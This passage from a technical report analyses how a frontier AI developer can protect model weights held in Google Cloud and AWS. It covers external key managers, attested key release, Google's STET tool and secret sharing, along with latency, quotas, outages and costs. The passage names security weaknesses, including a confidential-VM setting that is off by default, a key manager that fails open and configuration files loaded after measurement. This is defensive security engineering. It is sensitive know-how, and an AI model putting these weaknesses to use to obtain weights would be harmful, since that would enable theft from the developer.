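The request now comes from software the developer wrote, so it can include a job number or the name of the file. But the key service recognises that software by a credential, and Google Cloud warns that anyone who has the credential can get the key. The loading program needs the credential on the rented server, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, points out that the host of an ordinary virtual machine can examine the machine's memory. An intruder on the host could copy the credential and send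 requests that look like the developer's. They could also copy d or the decrypted weights without sending a request.

The developer also loses the provider's inner layer of encryption, so a break-in at its key service could expose readable data keys.

### Locking the data key to a verified machine

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor keeps the program in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A signed attestation identifies the software that started there by its *measurement*, a hash of the software's contents, so a changed program has a different measurement.

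Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to release a data key to such a machine. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular.) Let M be the measurement of the loading program:

1. The program generates a temporary key pair in its protected memory, with a public key pk and a private key sk.
2. The machine produces a signed attestation, A = Sign(M, pk).
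3. The program sends A and the encrypted data key C to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares M with its list of approved software.
5. It decrypts C to get d, encrypts d with pk and returns the result.
6. The program uses sk to recover d and decrypts the weights.

The provider's machines carry these messages but cannot decrypt the reply without sk. The signature has to cover pk, because otherwise somebody along the route could substitute their own public key and decrypt the data key. A thief who resent an old attestation would gain nothing, because the key service would encrypt d to a public key whose private key existed only in the original machine's memory.

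Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The provider's own key management system is the most convenient, but an attacker with the developer's administrator account could edit the key's policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer must then secure the service and check attestations correctly, which is hard to engineer. The service can also run inside the confidential machine's protected memory, so that the key never leaves that machine.

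RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the top two as effectively requiring the third place. This conflicts with keeping an independent record because the provider would again control the network and power of the machine that writes the log. A developer might resolve the conflict by requiring two approvals for each key release, one from inside the protected memory and one from the developer's own building.

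The two companies recommend logging use of the key service, wherever it runs. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline until somebody needs to load the weights. A thief's request would then fail most of the time, even with a valid credential.

### Google's ubiquitous data encryption

In 2021, Google announced ubiquitous data encryption, a product that combines both changes. It joins an external key manager to Google's confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory. At the time, it worked only with Thales' CipherTrust key manager, according to Lee and Saboori in *Trust Google Cloud more with ubiquitous data encryption*.

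Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* describes four arrangements, which differ in where the data key is generated and which machines can have it decrypted. In the one that suits finished weights on the developer's premises, the developer's own computer generates the data key, and only a confidential virtual machine can have it decrypted. For a checkpoint produced by training in the cloud, a confidential virtual machine can generate the key instead.

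The developer runs Google's Split-Trust Encryption Tool (STET) at both ends. For an upload, STET generates a 256-bit data key, encrypts the file and has the key manager encrypt the data key. A load takes these steps:

1. STET, running in the confidential virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the key manager.
2. It offers the kinds of evidence it can supply about the machine. The key manager replies with the kinds it requires, or with an error if the offer is not good enough.
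3. STET sends the evidence. The key manager evaluates it and links the result to the session.
4. STET sends the encrypted data key through the session.
5. The key manager applies the developer's policy, decrypts the data key and returns it through the same session.
6. STET decrypts the file.

The encrypted session serves the same purpose as the temporary key pair. Lee and Saboori write that decryption fails if a program tries the same load on an ordinary virtual machine.

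That result depends on a setting that requires a confidential virtual machine, which Thales' *Google Cloud EKM APIs* lists as off by default for both encryption and decryption. A developer that overlooked it could complete the set-up and still release data keys to ordinary machines.

The evidence is also narrower than the general design allows, because the log would identify the machine more reliably than the program it runs. The key manager can identify the machine, but Thales lists no field for a software measurement in its basic policy. It also accepts policies in Rego, a language for writing access rules, but Thales' example Rego policy does not test a measurement either.

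The key manager has another weakness. It checks the evidence with a public key that it requests from Google, and if it can't get that key, it logs an error and lets encryption and decryption proceed, according to Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoints*. A developer should treat that error as an alarm and ask Thales whether the key manager can be set to refuse those requests instead.

The key manager logs sessions, attestations and requests. A session lasts up to 600 seconds and can include many requests, so a server that loaded 400 files in eight minutes might present its attestation evidence once and then make 400 requests. Thales says customers can match each request to its session and to the evidence, if any, presented for that session. A developer could search the log for decryptions without attestation and expect to find none.

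When customers use STET through gsutil, Google's command-line storage tool, it decrypts each file and writes the readable version to disk, according to Google Cloud's public description of the software. An image of that disk would contain the model. STET can instead pass its output straight to another program, so a developer can keep the readable weights in protected memory. STET also reports which external key it used. The developer should check this at every upload, because someone who changed the settings could have the data key encrypted under a different key with a weaker policy.

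### Splitting the data key

STET can restore some of the protection that the developer lost along with the provider's inner layer of encryption. It splits the data key into shares, and a different key service encrypts each share. One service can be the developer's and the other Google's Cloud KMS.

The method is Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version with two shares, the program picks a random number a and computes, modulo a large prime:

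s₁ = d + a

s₂ = d + 2a

Either share alone reveals nothing about d, because a could be any number. Together they give the data key:

d = 2s₁ − s₂

A thief who broke into the developer's key service would get only s₁. Google's key service would handle only s₂, so its staff could not recover the data key without the developer's service or the machine that loads the weights.

The settings also allow more shares than decryption needs. With three shares and a threshold of two, decryption would still work if one key service failed, but two outside services could recover the data key without a request to the developer's key service. A developer that wants a complete record has to make its own share necessary for every decryption.

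### Whether Google still offers it

Ubiquitous data encryption still appears to be available in late 2026, though Google does not promote it much. An older version of Thales' documentation, *Google External Key Manager Ubiquitous Data Encryption Resources*, marks it as a technical preview for non-production use. Thales' newer instructions, which were online in June 2026, do not include that warning. Google Cloud still documented STET in August.

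Support also appears limited. Google Cloud describes STET as "not an officially supported Google product". In February 2026, Google Cloud listed Thales' key manager among the systems that rely on its attestation results, but by May it had removed the name. A developer should get a commitment from both companies before depending on this product for its most valuable files.

### What an entry can now show

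| | Ordinary external key | Encryption before upload | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of the request | Provider's key management system | Developer's loading program | Loading program in protected memory |
| Where a readable data key exists in the cloud | Provider's key management system and usually its storage service | Ordinary memory of the server | Protected memory of the server |
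| What the entry identifies | Google's justification code, or the caller's name from AWS | The credential, and any details the program adds | The measured software, the machine, or both |
| Who could make the entry false | Somebody who controls the provider's key systems | Anybody with a copy of the credential | Somebody who can forge an attestation |

Suppose an intruder controls Google's key systems and wants a checkpoint. A request falsely coded CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS would succeed with an ordinary external key but fail with attested release, because it would have no valid attestation. The intruder could start the developer's approved program on a suitable machine, but the program would receive the weights and, if it works properly, keep them from the intruder. The log would also show a machine that the developer never started.

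The measurement identifies the loading program but not the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any secrets in the program, so one program can load many models. If each checkpoint had its own external key, a log entry would identify both the program and the model. For example, it could show that program M on machine X received the data key for checkpoint 7.

### Who signs the attestation

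Attestation helps against a dishonest provider only if the provider cannot forge it. On Google Cloud, the signature may come from a hardware module or from a *virtual trusted platform module*, which is software that Google manages, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Google's software reports on the boot loader and the kernel, the core of the operating system. AMD's security processor reports on the hardware and firmware, so its signature gives the developer a source outside Google for those, but not for the boot loader or the kernel.

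The evidence types in Thales' interface match the virtual module, so the signature in ubiquitous data encryption probably comes from Google's software. An intruder who controlled that software might be able to forge the signature. The product protects well against an employee who can read a host's memory, but less well against someone who controls the systems that issue the evidence.

A developer must also decide who checks the evidence. Google Cloud runs a service that compares it with Google's reference values and issues a signed result. A key service that accepts this result without checking the evidence itself relies on Google again. Customers can use open-source tools to get the underlying reports and check them themselves. They can also use Intel's verification service. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports that this service has become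 generally available for Confidential Space, Google's product for running approved software on protected machines.

AWS introduced attestation for its ordinary rented servers in September 2025. The customer builds a machine image and gets a hash of its entire contents. AWS's NitroTPM module signs a document containing the hash of what the server started, and customers can restrict a key to servers whose hash matches that of the image (AWS, 2025). This comes closer than Google's product to identifying all the software, but both the signature and the key policy check depend on AWS.

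The developer can move the check to its own key service, but AWS says customers who do this must build their own way to receive and validate attestation documents. An ordinary external key store can't be used for this because its request metadata has no field for an attestation, so the loading program has to contact the developer's key service directly.

### What an approved program can still do

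The approved program has to decrypt the weights, so attestation cannot prevent it from misusing them. If the program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, or a hidden function that sends the weights elsewhere, the measurement still matches and the log entry looks normal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties review the source code and use a reproducible build. Each party compiles it separately and confirms that the results are identical, which reveals any code added by a compromised build machine.

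If the developer fixes a flaw in a program but leaves the earlier version on its approved list, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. The developer should remove the old version's measurement from the list immediately. It should also log every change to the list, since an employee who can add a program can approve one that leaks the weights.

A measurement usually describes how the machine started, so it can miss later changes. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, a lasting change made after launch alters the measurement only after a restart. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that WhatsApp's system loaded configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those files to run unapproved code, and the machine would still have passed attestation. A developer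 therefore has to include settings in the measurement or have the program reject any it does not expect.

Attested release also doesn't add entries to the developer's record after the weights are loaded. Protected memory makes it much harder for the provider's staff to copy the weights from a running server, but if someone succeeds, the record won't show it.

Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to withstand them. That is a serious limit when the suspect works in the data centre, and RAND's top two levels call for protection against physical attacks.

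### GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips

A frontier model runs mainly on accelerators, which are separate from the processor that starts the virtual machine. If only the processor's memory is protected, the weights lose that protection when they move to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The accelerator can have its own encryption and attestation, or the provider can attach an unprotected accelerator to a protected machine and block all other access to it. They warn that the second solution is "not airtight", since the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

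NVIDIA's GPUs are the furthest along in confidential computing, which the H100 supports natively. Google's confidential GPU machines, which pair the GPU with Intel's protected memory, were generally available by November 2025, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. In June 2026, Google added a preview of machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, which is a newer chip but not the type that usually runs the largest models.

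Support on one chip may not be enough for a frontier model. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the chips constantly exchange data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of those connections from their analysis, so a developer would have to ask about the connections as well as the chips.

Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reviewed the market some time after November 2025. Google does have a version for its own use, Private AI Compute, which runs on TPUs and handles requests from users of Google's own products. Google says that it extended its hardware security to TPUs from the sixth generation, Trillium, onwards. Only software that passes attestation can run on the protected machines, and administrators cannot access it.

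NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, including the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based platform for confidential computing. The technology therefore exists, but Google built it to protect its users' data on its own service. A developer that rents TPUs needs Google to offer customers attestation evidence that the developer's key service can check.

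**Amazon's Trainium chips** get their protection from the server around them. AWSInsider (2024) reported AWS's claim that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access these servers or the data customers send to accelerators, including Trainium. According to a transcript of an AWS talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the new server attestation also covers GPU and AI accelerator machines. AWS describes a measurement of the machine image but not a separate statement signed by the Trainium chip. The developer can therefore learn which software started on the server but must rely on AWS's claim that nobody else can reach the chip.

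Anthropic runs Claude on all three kinds of chip, and elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A strict key service would not release weights to the TPUs until Google supports attestation for customers. For now, it would be more practical to encrypt the copy for each kind of chip under its own external key, so the log at least shows which copy somebody could have read.

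### What developers have promised

Anthropic gives model weight security as one of its two main reasons for working on confidential inference. It says it is "researching and building" the technology, which does not commit it to loading Claude's weights only on attested machines by a certain date. The design it published with Pattern Labs is labelled version 1.0 and covers running models but not training them.

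Apple has gone further in practice, though mainly to protect its users' data. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, would extend to machines in Google's cloud, using technology from Intel and NVIDIA. Google says the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. An AI developer that rents billions of dollars of chips might have enough bargaining power to ask for the same.

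## What external keys cost in latency, availability and money

An external key makes the provider's cloud depend on a service that the developer has to keep running. If that service is slow, overloaded or down, nobody, including the developer, can open the stored weights. Google Cloud describes using external keys as a trade-off between reliable workloads and control over data.

### Time limits and distance

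AWS KMS waits up to 250 milliseconds for the customer's proxy to answer. Google Cloud allows the key manager 150 milliseconds, measured from the Cloud KMS location that handles the request. If the answer comes later, the key request fails, just as it would if the key service were switched off, and so does the read or write that needed it.

The network uses up much of this time. According to AWS, a request may need three round trips: one to open the connection, one to set up its encryption, and one for the request and answer. AWS therefore recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its data centre and the customer's. Three such trips take

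3 × 35 ms = 105 ms

which leaves 145 milliseconds for the proxy, the key manager and the log. If Google's limit has to cover the same three trips, only 45 milliseconds remain.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s, so a 35-millisecond round trip allows a distance of at most

200,000 km/s × 0.035 s ÷ 2 = 3,500 km

Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the practical maximum distance is shorter. A key service in Virginia could not reliably serve a data centre in Tokyo, about 11,000 km away. One round trip would take at least 110 milliseconds, and three would take at least 330, which is more than either provider allows.

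A developer that runs its models on several continents therefore needs a key service on each. If every site held the same external key, a break-in at any of them would expose every copy of the weights, so giving each region its own key would be safer.

Distance from the key manager is harder to plan for in Google's multi-regions, because the data centre that takes over an application may be further away, making key requests more likely to time out. Google Cloud recommends using a multi-region only if the key manager can respond quickly to requests from anywhere in it.

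The type of connection also matters, because speed varies more over the public internet than over a private connection. AWS suggests that customers might use the internet while evaluating the product and switch to a private connection for production.

These time limits apply only to requests from the provider's key management system. With attested key release, the developer's loading program contacts the key service directly and can wait as long as the developer likes.

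### How fast key managers answer

Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports tests of version 2.11 of the company's own key manager. A test program sent the key manager simulated AWS encrypt requests from an increasing number of simultaneous simulated users. Thales reported how many requests the key manager completed per second and the time within which it answered 90% of them.

For each set-up, the table gives the highest request rate at which that time stayed under 250 milliseconds. The last column shows how long 400,000 requests would take at that rate, or at AWS's quota of 1,800 per second if the quota is lower.

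| Set-up tested by Thales | Requests per second | Time for 400,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory, one key manager with 16 processors, no security module | 6,080 | 3.7 minutes, because of AWS's quota |
| Same laboratory, one key manager with 8 processors, two security modules | 1,154 | 5.8 minutes |
| Test program in AWS, one key manager in Google's cloud, no security module | 590 | 11 minutes |
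| Test program in AWS, two key managers in Google's cloud, two security modules on premises | 406 | 16 minutes |
| Test program in AWS, one key manager in Google's cloud, one security module on premises | None of the rates tested | – |

Thales says the key manager in the last set-up met the 250-millisecond limit at 239 requests per second, but it measured a 90th-percentile response time of 254 milliseconds at that rate, the lightest load it tested.

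If the 90th-percentile response time is just under the limit, up to a tenth of requests may still time out, which is too many for loading weights. A server reading 400 objects might have to repeat 40 requests. The repeats slow the load and add entries to the developer's log, where they could hide an intruder's requests.

The network delay between the two clouds was only 29 milliseconds, within AWS's recommendation. The round trip between the key manager and the security module adds delay too, and Thales recommends keeping it to 25 milliseconds or less. A software key manager avoids that trip and was faster in every comparable test, but it protects the external key less well.

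Thales warns that results will differ elsewhere, and it tested only encryption, whereas loading a model requires decryption. A developer should therefore test decryption itself, at the request rate it would need if all its servers restarted at once.

### Loading a thousand copies

AWS and Google also limit how many requests they will send. AWS's *Request quotas* still listed a limit of 1,800 per second for each external key store in September 2026. Its table marks this quota as not adjustable, but its introduction says that only the quota for AWS's own dedicated security modules is fixed, so it is unclear whether AWS will raise the limit for external key stores. For ordinary keys, a customer can make up to 100,000 requests per second in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

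Google's limit is much lower. Since February 2026, Google has measured key use in tokens. Google Cloud's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 10,000 tokens per second in each region and counts each operation with an external key as 100 tokens, so the default limit is 100 such operations per second. Google may let customers exceed their quota for other kinds of keys if it has spare capacity, but it strictly enforces the quota for external keys.

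Suppose a developer starts 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy reads the 400 separately encrypted objects that make up the checkpoint:

1,000 × 400 = 400,000 requests

400,000 ÷ 1,800 per second ≈ 222 seconds on AWS

400,000 ÷ 100 per second = 4,000 seconds on Google Cloud

The AWS figure is tolerable. If each copy of a 2 TB model arrives over a 100 gigabit per second connection, the transfer alone takes 160 seconds, and the key requests can run at the same time. The servers would then wait about a minute longer than without an external key, whereas on Google Cloud they would need more than an hour.

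The developer can reduce the number of requests, but each entry in its record then covers more data.

| Way of loading 1,000 copies | Key requests | AWS at 1,800 per second | Google Cloud at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy reads 400 objects, each in 50 parts | 20 million | 3.1 hours | 56 hours, if every part needs a request |
| Each copy reads 400 whole objects | 400,000 | 222 seconds | 67 minutes |
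| Each copy has one data key | 1,000 | 0.6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One copy reads 400 objects and passes the weights to the others | 400 | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |

Fetching large objects in parts is a common way to speed up downloads, so a developer could make the 20 million requests by accident. The developer should check how its loading software reads files before turning on an external key.

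With one data key per copy, the developer still gets an entry for every copy that starts. The entry doesn't show how much of the model somebody read, but people usually start a copy to load the full model. Passing the weights from server to server loses more information, because the record then shows only one of the 1,000 loads.

Developers can also increase their capacity. Google Cloud customers can request a higher quota or divide their keys among several projects, according to *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas*. An AWS account can have up to ten custom key stores in a region, and the request quota applies to each separately, so ten external stores could in theory process 18,000 requests per second. The key service would also have to handle that load, however, and Thales' *AWS External Key Store Resources* recommends only one or two stores per deployment of its hosted service.

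The weights should not share a quota with less important data. Otherwise, an engineer running a large job on other files could use up Google's quota of 100 operations per second and stop the model from loading.

### What stops when the key service is down

A model that is already running does not stop immediately when the key service fails, because servers keep the weights they have loaded and attached disks keep working with the data keys in memory. Problems begin when something needs a new key release.

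| Operation | During an outage of the key service |
|---|---|
| Answering users from servers that have loaded the weights | Continues |
| Reading and writing on a disk attached before the outage | Continues |
| Restarting a crashed server | Fails when the server has to read the weights from storage |
| Adding servers to meet demand | Fails for the same reason |
| Saving a training checkpoint to object storage | Fails, because the new object needs an encrypted data key |
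| Resuming training from a stored checkpoint | Fails |

AWS warns that if it cannot reach an external key, customers will be unable to start virtual machines or store or retrieve S3 objects that depend on that key. The same happens when the developer's service refuses a request, for instance because its policy denies the request's justification code.

A company that sells access to its model may not notice a short outage of its external key service at a quiet time. But it cannot restart crashed servers or add new ones during the outage, so it slowly loses capacity. If the outage came during the daily rise in demand, the company would run short of capacity much sooner.

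Training is more exposed to key service outages because a large training run saves its progress regularly. If a save fails, the chips can continue, but a later crash will lose all the work since the last successful save. After a crash, the run cannot resume until the key service returns. The developer could keep a spare disk attached that is encrypted under the same external key, and save to it during an outage. Saving to a disk under an ordinary AWS key would also work, but the developer's access record would not cover that copy.

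A second failure can occur when the key service comes back online. If hundreds of servers have been waiting, they may all send requests at once, exceed the quota or the time limit, and try again. Google advises key services to handle the requests they can and reject the rest. The developer should also start the servers in groups and have its loading software wait longer after each failed attempt.

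### How much downtime to expect

A key service with 99.9% availability can be down for 0.1% of the time. In a 30-day month, that is

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

A second replica (a complete copy of the service) greatly reduces downtime if the two fail independently. Both would then be down together for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time, which is 2.6 seconds a month.

Real replicas share causes of failure, such as a faulty software update or an expired certificate. Suppose each replica is still down 0.1% of the time, but a tenth of that comes from faults that stop both. The service is then unavailable for

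0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

of the time, or about 4.4 minutes a month. That is 100 times as long as with independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared faults. A third replica would hardly help if the same faults stopped it too.

The network connection can limit availability just as much. Google Cloud describes configurations for its private links with 99.9% and 99.99% availability. At 99.9%, the link alone could be down for 43 minutes a month, no matter how many replicas of the key manager there are. The 99.99% configuration reduces this to about 4 minutes but requires links in more than one Google Cloud region.

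Most of Google Cloud's advice therefore concerns keeping replicas independent. Besides the minimum numbers of replicas and machines, it recommends that customers:

- give replicas separate power supplies
- change the software or settings of one replica at a time, with a tested way to undo the change
- test the health of the whole system, since a check of the network connection alone misses many faults
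- let changes to keys and policies spread slowly.

A mistaken policy is especially dangerous because the key service copies it to every replica. If an engineer accidentally blocked the code for customer access, every replica would start refusing ordinary loads. Google suggests showing the engineer how many recent requests a new policy would have rejected, which the developer can get from its key-release record.

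Keeping the record complete can reduce availability. A key service that refuses requests when it can't write to its log will stop working if the log fails. If all the service's replicas write to one central log server, a failure of that server will stop them all. Each machine should save entries on its own disk first and copy them to the central log soon afterwards.

### Losing the external key

Unlike an outage, the loss of an external key is permanent. The stored ciphertext still exists, but nobody can remove its outer layer of encryption, and both providers warn that they cannot recover the data.

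The consequences of losing a key depend on whether an unencrypted copy of the weights exists. If the model is in service when its key disappears, the developer could copy the weights from a running server and encrypt them again under a new key. An archived checkpoint may have no unencrypted copy, in which case the developer would have to repeat the training to replace it.

Google recommends keeping backups in several places and using a deletion process that allows time to recover from accidents and bugs. Replicas do not replace these backups, because a mistaken deletion may spread to every replica within minutes.

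To check that it can restore a backup, the developer should practise on spare equipment with a key that protects a dummy file, and log each exercise.

### Who answers for a failure

The provider is responsible for keeping an ordinary key available, but AWS makes customers who use external keys responsible for the availability, durability and latency of key operations, and for finding and fixing faults in their own equipment. AWS remains responsible for contacting the proxy promptly and for its own security standards.

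Google Cloud says it has no control over the availability of an external key, and refers customers to a separate service agreement for Cloud External Key Manager. Before relying on that agreement, a developer should check how it treats a timeout when the two companies disagree about whose network was slow. Google also tells customers to have a support contract with the maker of the key manager, because its staff can't fix external systems.

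A developer can pay another company to take on some of the work of running the key service. Fortanix offers a service agreement for its hosted key manager, but doesn't offer the same assurance for equipment on the customer's premises, where network connections and firewall rules can affect availability. It tells customers to weigh data protection against availability before choosing an external key. Compensation under such an agreement is unlikely to cover a frontier developer's losses if its model could not load.

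AWS says that for most customers, the greater risk to availability and latency will outweigh the perceived security benefits of external keys. Its launch announcement quotes one of the product managers warning that customers would be running a vital connection themselves, over "a very fragile path".

### What it costs in money

The cloud providers' own charges are small. At launch, AWS charged $1 per key per month, the same as for an ordinary key, and nothing extra for external storage. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* listed $3 per month for each active version of an external key in March 2025, compared with $1 for a key in Google's security modules and $0.06 for one in software. Both providers also charge for key operations. Rotating a Google key adds a version, and the developer keeps paying for the old version as long as it is needed to read old files.

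AWS warns that total costs are likely to rise substantially because the customer has to buy security modules and maintain its side of the system. In an older guide, AWS told customers to expect to pay at least $1,000 a month for each module they rented in its cloud. Those modules could not hold external keys for AWS, which have to be kept outside its cloud, but comparable equipment elsewhere may cost about as much. Google's minimum layouts have six machines, or twelve for a multi-region deployment, although not every machine needs its own module.

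Staff would probably cost far more. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs the developer $300,000 a year, the total is at least $1.5 million a year.

| Item | Estimated cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's charge for 100 external keys | $1,200 on AWS or $3,600 on Google Cloud | Listed prices, with one version of each key and no charges for operations |
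| Six to twelve security modules | $72,000 to $144,000 | AWS's older rental price |
| Five engineers | $1.5 million | Assumed cost of $300,000 each |
| Key manager licences and support | Depends on the vendor | AWS refers customers to vendors for prices |
| Private network links | Depends on capacity and location | At least two separate routes for high availability |

A developer that already has engineers on duty around the clock could pay less by having them cover the key system too. It could also save on licences by building its own proxy from AWS's free sample, but it would then have to maintain the code. A developer that uses several clouds or operates on several continents would need more equipment and links, so a few million dollars a year seems a reasonable estimate for a large developer.

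Idle chips are another expense. At 25 chips per copy, 1,000 copies of the 2 TB model need 25,000 chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a delay of 222 seconds wastes at most about $3,000, and one of 4,000 seconds wastes about $56,000. A training run on 100,000 chips would lose $144,000 if it stopped for the 43 minutes of downtime a month that 99.9% availability allows, so a second replica quickly pays for itself.

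### Why a frontier developer might pay

Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon total $110 billion by 2036, or roughly $11 billion a year. Even if external keys cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.05% of the annual payments. For a small company with the same number of machines to maintain, the cost could easily exceed the value of the data.

A frontier developer can also limit the operational risk more easily than many of the customers AWS is advising. A bank that put all its databases under external keys would depend on its key service for thousands of operations a day. The weights of a few models are a small set of files that the developer's own software loads, often at planned times. AWS advises customers to use external keys only for their most critical workloads and ordinary keys for everything else.

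An outage costs money until somebody repairs it, but a developer can never recall a stolen copy of the weights. The developer could therefore reasonably accept several hours of downtime a year for a modest reduction in the chance of theft.

AWS's experience counts against using external keys without a legal need for them. AWS says that some customers without such a need asked for external keys, but all of them chose an ordinary option after comparing the benefits with the operating costs. To choose external keys, an AI developer in the same position would need to believe that a compromise of the provider is a real possibility and that its own engineers can run a key service well.

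The drawbacks of external keys are much smaller for weights that nobody is using. A developer could put its archived checkpoints and unreleased models under external keys and keep the model it serves to users under an ordinary key. The key service would receive few requests, Google's quota would rarely matter, and an hour's outage would at worst delay an experiment. The developer would still have to protect the external key from loss, which is the most damaging failure for an archived model.
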